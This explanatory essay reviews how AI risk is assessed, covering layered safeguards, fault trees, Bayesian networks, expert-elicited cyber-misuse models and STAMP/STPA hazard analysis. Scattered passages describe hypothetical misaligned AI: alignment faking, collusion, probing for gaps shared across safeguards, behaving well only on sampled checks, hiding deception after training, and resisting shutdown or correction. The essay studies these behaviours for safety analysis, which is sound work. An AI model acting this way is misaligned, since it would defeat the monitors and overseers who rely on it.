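| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4, and 1 unclear |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3, and 1 unclear |
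| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, leads to misbehaviour in many areas | 4 |
| Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| What a model learns in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations | 6 |

All five weaknesses of human feedback also affect AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a developer who used these three techniques together would have three slices with holes in the same five places. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. Dung and Mai want more research on whether developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also avoid most of the common weaknesses, but companies in a race would probably not use them because they are so costly, so the paper suggests public funding.

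The marks are based on the authors' judgement, which they call exploratory, rather than on experiments. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text describes iterated amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, while its table marks the technique as vulnerable to neither. The table's counts cannot be used in the four-layer calculation, because two techniques can share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions. The analysis covers training and design but not monitoring or limits on access, which may fail for different reasons and so add more protection than another training method would.

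### When failures are not random

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, regard Swiss cheese as an outdated model "in which failure is assumed to be random". They think risk depends on how a whole system is organised, including the people who run it. They also criticise organisations that multiply the low failure rates of separate parts and then ignore the tiny result. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a course on system safety, the model also leaves out common-cause failures and a system's gradual drift towards higher risk.

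The criticism applies more to the popular diagram than to Reason's own account. Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to recur in patterns. One latent condition, such as a shortage of staff, can open holes in several slices at once. Perneger points out that Reason's versions from 1995 and 1997 showed some of these underlying causes, but the simpler picture published in 2000 left them out.

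Analysts can answer part of the objection by modelling dependence. They can add a term for each known shared cause, as in the four-layer example, or use fault trees and Bayesian networks to trace which safeguards rely on the same thing. Developers can also test their safeguards together, as Yang did. Neither modelling nor testing helps with a shared cause that nobody has thought of and that never appears in the tests.

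It also fails when a capable AI system is looking for the gaps. The miss rates describe how often ordinary cases get through, but the system would choose unusual ones. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a random guess has the same 1 in 10,000 chance as a case facing four independent safeguards. Someone who could feel each dial click into place would need at most 40 tries. A better estimate of the correlation between the dials would not fix this, because the chance of success now depends on what the person can learn. Yang warns that the measured results offer no assurance against an attacker who targets the cases that all the safeguards miss.

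Layers can still help if a failed attempt sets off an alarm. If staff stop the system after its first failure, it cannot learn from further attempts. Like an off switch, this depends on people noticing in time, and a system might wait until it was confident of succeeding. Limits on what a system can access depend less on predicting what it will try. An agent cannot delete a backup on a disconnected disk, however well it searches the network, though a capable enough agent might persuade somebody to plug the disk in.

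## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

The Swiss cheese diagram shows that safeguards can fail together but can't be used to calculate how often. For that, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they split a disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates using logic. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of two of the main tools, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

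Such estimates let regulators set numerical limits. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A similar rule for AI would require a way to calculate the failure rate.

### A ransomware attack on a hospital

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means one is enough. In this example, with invented numbers, criminals use AI to try to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom.

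- Criminals lock the records (AND): 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14
  - They get into the network (OR): 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28
    - An AI-written email tricks an employee into revealing a password: 0.2
    - An AI agent finds a flaw in the hospital's website: 0.1
  - The hospital's monitoring misses them: 0.5

The criminals stay out only if both the email and the search for a flaw fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the email would work 10% of the time without AI and the search 2%, then AI raises the chance of locked records from about 6% to 14%. Researchers call such an increase "uplift".

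The hospital can also use the tree to choose between safeguards. Halving the chance that monitoring misses the criminals would cut the risk from 14% to 7%, while halving the chance that the email works would cut it only to 9.5%.

An event tree works forwards from an event to its possible results. This one starts with the locked records.

| Do staff isolate the infected computers in time? | Do the backups work? | Probability | Result |
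|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.6) | Yes (0.9) | 0.076 | A day of disruption |
| Yes (0.6) | No (0.1) | 0.008 | One department loses its records |
| No (0.4) | Yes (0.5) | 0.028 | Weeks of disruption |
| No (0.4) | No (0.5) | 0.028 | The hospital loses all its records |

Each probability is the 0.14 from the fault tree multiplied by the two figures in its row. If staff are slow, the malware has more time to reach the backups, so they are less likely to work. Together, the two trees form a bow-tie diagram with probabilities, in which the locking of the records is the central event.

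### What a Bayesian network adds

The fault tree treats getting in and evading the monitoring as independent, but criminals with a very capable AI model would probably be better at both. A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it. The hospital example needs only one extra node, for whether the criminals have a very capable AI model.

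| The criminals' AI model | Probability | They get in | Monitoring misses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the two rows, the criminals still get in 28% of the time and monitoring still misses 50% of them. But the probability of locked records is now

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.172

The risk is 17% rather than 14%, because the criminals who are most likely to get in are also the hardest to detect.

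The network can also use evidence about one step to update the estimate for another. If the hospital learns that criminals have got in, the probability that they have a strong model rises, by Bayes' theorem, from 20% to (0.2 × 0.6) / 0.28, or about 43%. The chance that monitoring will miss their next moves then rises from 50% to 61%.

The price is that someone has to fill in the tables. A node with ten yes-or-no influences has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to cover.

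### Adapting the methods to AI

An early application to AI had no numbers at all. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a system that can start the process.
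- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree resembles Carlsmith's list of premises, but it also branches below each condition and shows where people could intervene, for example with boards that review risky research or restrictions built into the AI. Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They thought the tree could still help people communicate and decide which early events to watch for.

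*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear industry's methods do not transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody put in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace pathways forwards from these features to harm in society, and backwards from that harm.

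They also ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, rather than give an exact probability. For misuse, an assessor can multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance of harm if they do. With invented values of 20%, 1% and 10%, the result is 1 in 5,000. If each value could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 185, so even a tenfold band may be too narrow.

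### From test scores to annual losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further and try to estimate losses in dollars. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, their example lists give 560 combinations, which they narrow to a small representative set.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
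3. Estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose measures of AI ability that bear on each factor, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if a particular task were the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve.
6. Combine the estimates.

With invented numbers, if 20 criminal groups each attack 5 hospitals a year, succeed 14% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, the expected loss is

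20 × 5 × 0.14 × $2 million = $28 million a year

Nobody knows these figures exactly, so each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

Murray and colleagues turn each set of answers about a probability into a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and they are about 90% confident that the true value lies between 10% and 40%. Beta(5, 17) fits these answers well. It peaks at 20%, but its mean is 5/22, or about 23%, because the range extends further above the peak than below it.

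Numbers of attackers and sums of money can exceed 1, so they need a stretched version of the curve, with a mean of

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

If the best guess is 20 groups and the limits are 10 and 120, the mean is 35. The mean is well above the best guess because there is a small chance of a very high number.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each curve, calculates the annual loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of losses, which a user can use to estimate, for instance, the chance that the loss exceeds $1 billion. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values, not chance variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

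### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Because this took so much of the experts' time, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts and make estimates for all nine scenarios.

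The AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors alone explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The estimates rose further for a future AI model able to solve every task in the benchmarks.

In the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which can lower the expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. In the criminal groups example, narrowing the range from 10–120 to 15–25 cuts the mean from 35 to 20. Some of the apparent reduction may therefore come from how the simulated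 experts expressed uncertainty.

Humans and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so halving all three would cut the expected loss to an eighth. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

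Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. The figures are also out of date as estimates of present risk, because developers have released much more capable models since October 2025.

### A network for setting thresholds

Companies' capability thresholds are usually yes-or-no tests, such as whether an AI gives an attacker "meaningful" or "significant" help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these tests with a Bayesian network that gives the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. The network would include defences and attackers' behaviour as well as the AI's capabilities.

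They illustrate the idea with phishing. The nodes include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can tailor them to a target, how much of an attack it can automate, and how many attacks take place. Evidence for these nodes could come from benchmarks, experiments, crime statistics and expert opinion. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked a link in messages from a fully automated system, about the same as for messages from human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing.

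Modellers can combine such an experiment with an expert's opinion by treating the opinion as if it were a small experiment. Suppose an expert expects 20% of people to click, and the modellers count this as 2 clicks in 10 trials. If 22 of 40 people then click in a real test, the new estimate is (2 + 22) / (10 + 40) = 48%. The estimate depends on how much weight the opinion gets, and would be 30% if the opinion counted as 100 trials.

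Attack counts are harder to use. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but these counts do not measure how much of the increase AI caused.

Once the network is built, users can change one node at a time to see which AI ability would raise the risk most, or which defence would lower it most. The network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little say in that decision.

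### What 22 experts found missing

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts for their September 2026 paper to discuss the problems that remain. One of the hardest is checking whether a model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers, but not the whole model.

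Modellers can study only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so the total risk they calculate may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. That is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a low total cannot show that a system is safe. Modellers of cyberattacks can draw on a detailed public catalogue of attackers' methods, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

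Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which the paper says is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be related, which is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Estimating every relationship would add many more uncertain numbers, which is a reason to keep models small.

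In the hospital example, ignoring the relationship between just two quantities, the number of criminal groups and their success rate, can make the expected loss too low. With an average of 20 groups and a 14% success rate, the expected loss was $28 million. But easy targets attract more criminals. Suppose half the time there are 10 groups with a 5% success rate, and half the time there are 30 groups with a 23% success rate. The averages are the same, but the expected loss is now $37 million. In their account of the six-step method, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this relationship.

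A standard Bayesian network also can't represent feedback directly, because it is acyclic, meaning that its arrows never lead from a node back to itself. For example, successful attacks lead hospitals to improve their monitoring, and criminals respond by changing their methods, which affects how many attacks succeed. Modellers can represent this loop by giving each variable a separate node for each month, so that January's attacks influence February's monitoring. But five variables then become 60 nodes over a year, each with its own table of probabilities.

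The experts were divided over simulated experts like those in the cyberattack study. Simulated experts are cheap and always available, but they may share the biases of the AI systems whose risks they are estimating.

### A refinery engineer's view

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* compares AI with oil refining. The essay gives the personal views of an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. Refineries plot each risk on a grid of yearly probability against consequences. The highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but the astronauts know the risk and choose to go.

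For AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, depending on the question's wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer believes a mature industry facing such a risk would halt operations at once.

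The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the engineer points out. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period rather than one project in one year, and the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. Compton could calculate the risk from known physics, whereas the 5% summarizes opinions, so someone who thinks those opinions are badly mistaken has no reason to accept the conclusion.

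The engineer also noted that refineries estimate the risk that remains after precautions, and knew of no leading AI company that had published such a figure. This criticism does not depend on the 5%. Anthropic's Risk Reports have since begun to cover the remaining risk, but an engineer could not place METR's verdict of "low" risk on the grid without knowing whether "low" meant one in a thousand or one in a million.

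The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training an AI model to pass tests for deception could turn an evident failure into a hidden one, because the model might learn to deceive without getting caught. The measured probability of failure would then fall while the real risk stayed the same or grew.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

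*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes using for AI an exercise that the American government already uses to estimate the cost of unprecedented terrorist attacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government set up a programme to share the largest losses from terrorism with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

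Most insurers have to take part, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would help officials plan countermeasures, and that insurers' habit of careful costing would discourage exaggerated fears. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread much further than a terrorist attack, but point out that insurers already know how to cost many of its effects, such as a failure of cloud services.

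In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this exercise supplies scenarios and their consequences but not the probabilities an insurer would need to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, while companies are adopting AI much faster. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses. Such a database would help most with frequent, moderate losses and little with unprecedented catastrophes. Insurance has no role in human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

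### False precision

The most common criticism of all these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. An expected loss of $28 million sounds more exact than "a serious loss", even if it comes from multiplying four guesses. Some of the workshop's experts worried that adding detail makes this problem worse when data are scarce. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to Monte Carlo simulation. Running a simulation a million times makes the result smoother but no more accurate if the experts' estimates were wrong.

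Defenders reply that a model is useful even before its numbers are reliable. In the hospital's fault tree, for example, every route passes through the monitoring, so halving the share of criminals that monitoring misses halves the risk, whatever the probabilities are. Halving the success rate of the emails can't reduce it by more. If the two improvements cost the same, the hospital can choose between them without estimating any probabilities. Chin also uses models without numbers, mapping the steps that lead to six kinds of AI catastrophe to find places to intervene.

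This defence does not work for thresholds. If the hospital's limit were a 10% risk of locked records, it would exceed that limit if monitoring missed 50% of criminals (a 14% risk) but not if monitoring missed 30% (an 8.4% risk). A regulator would need to know which figure was right. The experts at the workshop suggested building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the loss but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, people can act on that result without knowing the size of the loss.

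Using numbers can also expose mistakes that vague words would hide. A forecast that AI will increase losses tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that it will increase them "significantly". The odd results for espionage and large-company ransomware became visible because the researchers had to put figures on their assumptions.

But a model can mislead even if it contains no numbers. The hospital's tree leaves out the possibility that an employee could lock the records from inside without triggering the monitoring. If that were the most likely route, the hospital might be wrong to spend money on better monitoring.

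## Safety as a control problem: STAMP and STPA

Fault trees work best for disasters that happen because something fails, such as a valve, a backup or an employee's judgement. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many modern accidents happen even though every part does what its designers intended. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. An investigator using it identifies the limits the whole system had to stay within and asks why nothing kept it there.

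### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives the example of a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst inside and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers had intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

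The automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed. A second automatic system built the same way would not have helped, because it would also have closed the route to the flare. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

The claim that "no part failed" depends on what counts as a failure, since an investigator could say that the design or the testing failed. An engineer could have added the reaction to a fault tree, but people rarely add events they believe to be impossible. An analyst using STAMP would try to identify the belief that the reaction was impossible as an assumption the plant's safety depended on, and assign someone to check that it was still true.

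Leveson treats broken parts as one cause of accidents among several. In STAMP, losses occur when inadequate controls let a system violate a safety constraint, such as a maximum pressure. Risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than on a calculated probability of failure.

### The control loop

STAMP represents a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a team or a computer program) gives commands to keep a process within safe limits. An actuator carries out the commands, and a sensor sends the controller feedback on the results. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of what the process is doing. A human controller's process model is a mental model.

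*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the group chats of people it suspects of terrorism. The agent flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and human intelligence officers act on the flags. Other staff supervise the system.

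| Part of the loop | In the intelligence agency |
|---|---|
| Controller | The supervisors |
| Process model | What the supervisors believe about how the agent works and how well |
| Actuator | Staff who update the agent, change the terms it looks for or shut it down |
| Controlled process | The agent reading chats, and the officers who receive its flags |
| Sensor | Staff who check samples of flagged and unflagged chats |
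| Feedback | The results of those checks, and news of bomb plots from other sources |

Some invented numbers show how weak the feedback could be. Suppose the agent leaves 100,000 chats unflagged in a month, five of them about real plots, and the staff check a random 1%. The chance that they see at least one of the five is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

In most months they would find no missed plots and could easily conclude that the agent was working well.

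### Harm from a controller doing its job

A controller can cause harm even when it works as designed if its process model is wrong. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for any Google service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low, so it calculated a much smaller share. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

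The program had worked as designed. Google's engineers had concentrated on how it calculated the cuts and knew less about where its figures came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report often finding the same imbalance in other systems.

John Thomas, who helped develop Leveson's methods, gives an example from aviation. The tyres of a Learjet 60 disintegrated during take-off, and the pilots tried to stop by reversing the engines' thrust. Debris had damaged the sensors that showed whether the plane was on the ground, so the computer treated it as airborne, ignored the pilots' command and increased thrust. Four people died. Parts failed, but the computer's response would have been appropriate in flight.

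People make the same kind of mistake. The operators at Moerdijk had no instrument showing how fast the reactor's temperature was rising, so they thought it was warming up too slowly and added heat.

In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios for the intelligence agency, the agent finds patterns that indicate a bomb plot better than the supervisors' list of terms does, and starts using them instead. The supervisors notice unflagged chats that contain the terms and order the agent to flag them. The order is meant to correct an apparent fault, but it makes the agency more likely to miss a plot.

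This does not mean the agent should be free to ignore its supervisors. The supervisors could not use the same samples to tell an agent with a better method from one with a worse method. They would need different feedback, such as a test of both methods on chats from known plots.

### The four steps of STPA

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to apply STAMP before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes its four steps.

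The first step in STPA is to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, which is more specific than the usual sense of a source of danger. For the intelligence agency, the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the system must identify bombing threats.

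The second step is to draw the control structure, as in the table above. A real analysis may have many connected loops, with managers controlling the supervisors and regulators controlling the managers.

In the third step, the analyst goes through every command a controller can give and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the intelligence agency |
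|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when necessary | The supervisors leave an inadequate agent in use |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | They update an agent that was working well and introduce new errors |
| The timing or order is wrong | They withdraw an inadequate agent too late |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | They withdraw the agent, wrongly decide it is safe and put it back into use |

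The last two are easy to overlook. If a fault tree recorded only whether the supervisors withdrew the agent, a withdrawal two weeks after the bombing would count as a success. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because it can act much faster than its supervisors.

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which are explanations of why each unsafe command might occur or why a safe command might have no effect.

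### Two unsafe commands and their causes

The supervisors might leave an inadequate agent in use for reasons that arise in different parts of the loop:

- **Controller:** they cannot agree on what good performance would be, or they depend on the agent so heavily that they tolerate its mistakes.
- **Process model:** terrorists have adopted new code words, and the supervisors do not realise that the agent's performance has fallen.
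- **Sensor:** the agent can predict which chats the staff will check and behaves correctly only on those.
- **Controlled process:** the agent's developers trained it to value privacy, so it does not flag chats when doing so would identify someone. The supervisors do not know this.

The supervisors might also change the agent too late. They could notice the new code words and decide to add them to the list, but have to wait for tests and approvals. Meanwhile, the agent would miss chats that used the new words.

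Each cause needs a different remedy. The agency could choose its samples in a way the agent cannot predict, but this would not speed up slow approvals. A quicker approval process would help with new code words only if the supervisors knew about them. The agent is deceptive in only one of these scenarios, so people who see AI as a tool could use most of the analysis too.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

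In AI policy, "loss of control" means that people lose power over an AI system. Barrett and colleagues quote the EU's code of practice, which refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

In STAMP, "loss of control" applies to any system that leaves its safe limits, with or without AI. The explosion at Moerdijk is an example. Theo Klein, an engineer at Google, uses the phrase the same way in the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, describing accidents as "a control problem, not a failure problem". In the intelligence agency, the phrase can apply in one of its two senses but not the other.

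| | People can direct and stop the agent | People cannot direct or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The system identifies bombing threats | Normal operation | Loss of control in the policy sense: the agent resists shutdown but still flags every plot |
| The system misses a bombing threat | Loss of control in STAMP: the agent does not recognise new code words | Loss of control in both senses: the agent hides one group's plots and resists correction |

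An analyst could use STAMP to cover the top right case by adding a constraint that people must always be able to stop the agent. Without that constraint, resistance to shutdown would count as dangerous only once it led to a missed plot.

The difference also affects how people interpret incidents. A hundred losses of control in Leveson's sense might include no AI system that resisted its operators, so they would be weak evidence that such resistance is common.

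### The case for system safety in AI

System safety is the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2022 for applying it to AI. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on Dobbe's work, object that AI developers mostly test the model, measuring its accuracy, bias or alignment. A model can do well on all of these measures and still cause harm because of how people use it.

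They give the example of a model that American health services used to decide which patients should receive extra care. It used patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see the problem with this measure. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected the underestimate, because equally ill patients had different costs.

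Kroll and colleagues also warn, citing Dobbe, that many approaches to AI safety shift responsibility to front-line developers and users. A system safety analysis would include the managers who chose the product's purpose and set the deadlines.

People who accept this argument can still disagree about catastrophic risk. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" itself, especially from hypothetical future systems, because they think it distracts from risks in existing systems. Barrett and colleagues use the same theory but include human extinction among the possible losses. STPA cannot settle this disagreement because, in its first step, analysts choose which losses to study.

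### Evidence that STPA finds what other methods miss

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study of STPA that Google published in 2021. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that later analyses at Google took only weeks of an engineer's time each and found hundreds of ways systems could become unsafe.

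These results suggest that STPA is useful to a large software company, but they come from people who were promoting it there. The pilot had no comparison group of engineers who spent the same five months using another method. It also concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI catastrophe.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method worked but needed some changes. For example, the sepsis model normally advises a doctor, who makes the decision. If a hospital required doctors to follow its alerts, the model would in effect become the controller, and the analyst would need a different diagram.

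They also found a kind of loss scenario they consider specific to AI, in which developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it faster than anyone updates the safeguards. Other scenarios came from missing communication between teams. For example, developers had no way to report problems to the people who had collected their data.

Mylius analysed an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak its code. In one scenario, security staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers want to finish an important project. Mylius compared the results with an existing outline of a safety argument for the same agent and found several causes that the outline had not made explicit. But the outline's writers had not meant it to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

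These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems and get plausible results, but they don't show that STPA finds more hazards than other methods or prevents more accidents.

In the best comparison Leveson cites, experts examined a fertiliser plant before it opened. They used HAZOP, a standard method of looking for departures from intended conditions, such as no flow in a pipe. They recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automatic controls that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire and found the flaw, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

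The result is impressive, but it comes from a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident. To estimate fairly how often each method succeeds, researchers would need a set of plants chosen without regard to what either method had found. Leveson says such scientific comparisons are only beginning in the process industry.

### No probabilities

STPA identifies ways a loss could happen, but not how likely they are. An agency that could afford better sampling or faster updates, but not both, therefore couldn't use STPA to determine which option would prevent more bombings.

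Many supporters of STAMP regard this as an advantage because they distrust the numbers. A presentation published by AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, cites two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment in which results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The speaker adds that, for every accident they had seen, an assessment had shown that it could not happen. This observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who studies accidents mostly sees the assessments that turned out to be wrong.

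Engineers could also combine the methods by using STPA to find scenarios and then modeling the ones with enough data in a fault tree or Bayesian network. For scenarios without data, they could follow Mylius's suggestion and start with the hazards that would do the most damage.

### Dependence on the analyst's diagram

An analyst cannot examine a command missing from the diagram or protect against a loss missing from the list. The intelligence agency example lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowd. Under this list, an agent that flagged thousands of innocent people would create a hazard only if the extra flags hid a real threat. If the agency added wrongful arrest to the losses, flagging too many people would itself be a hazard.

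Larger diagrams take more work to analyze. Mylius's analysis includes at least 24 commands, so the four ways a command can be unsafe give up to 96 possibilities to check before anyone looks for causes. The method also takes effort to learn. Google began with a class of 40 employees in 2021 and later saw a need for its own training, although outside courses and consultants were available.

The diagram also goes out of date. Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* warns, in the chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, that safe designs often become unsafe when changes undermine the assumptions of the original analysis. Harel (2026) goes further, criticising STPA for assuming that designers can identify most of the dangerous scenarios in advance. Harel proposes a rival method, so the criticism is not neutral, but it is especially relevant to AI models that developers often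 update. An agency that replaced its agent would need to check which parts of the old analysis still applied.

### AI systems outside the worked example

Barrett and colleagues studied in detail only one simple arrangement, in which human controllers supervise a process that contains an AI system already in use. They left out controllers that combine people with AI, systems with no single controller, systems that modify themselves, and systems with several AI agents, such as those in the Hugging Face break-in.

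Self-modification would be difficult to model because it could change the control structure during the analysis. If the intelligence agency's agent could rewrite the software that selects chats for checking, it would control part of the sensor that its supervisors rely on. An analyst could add this to the diagram, but only after realising that the agent could do it.

There is no evidence yet about whether STPA would work for AI that exceeds human ability. Barrett and colleagues see some hope because engineers have used it on large organisations, where one chief executive directs thousands of people who together can do far more than any individual. They acknowledge that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive people. An executive can also rely on some employees to report on others, which would not work if all the AI agents were copies of one deceptive model.

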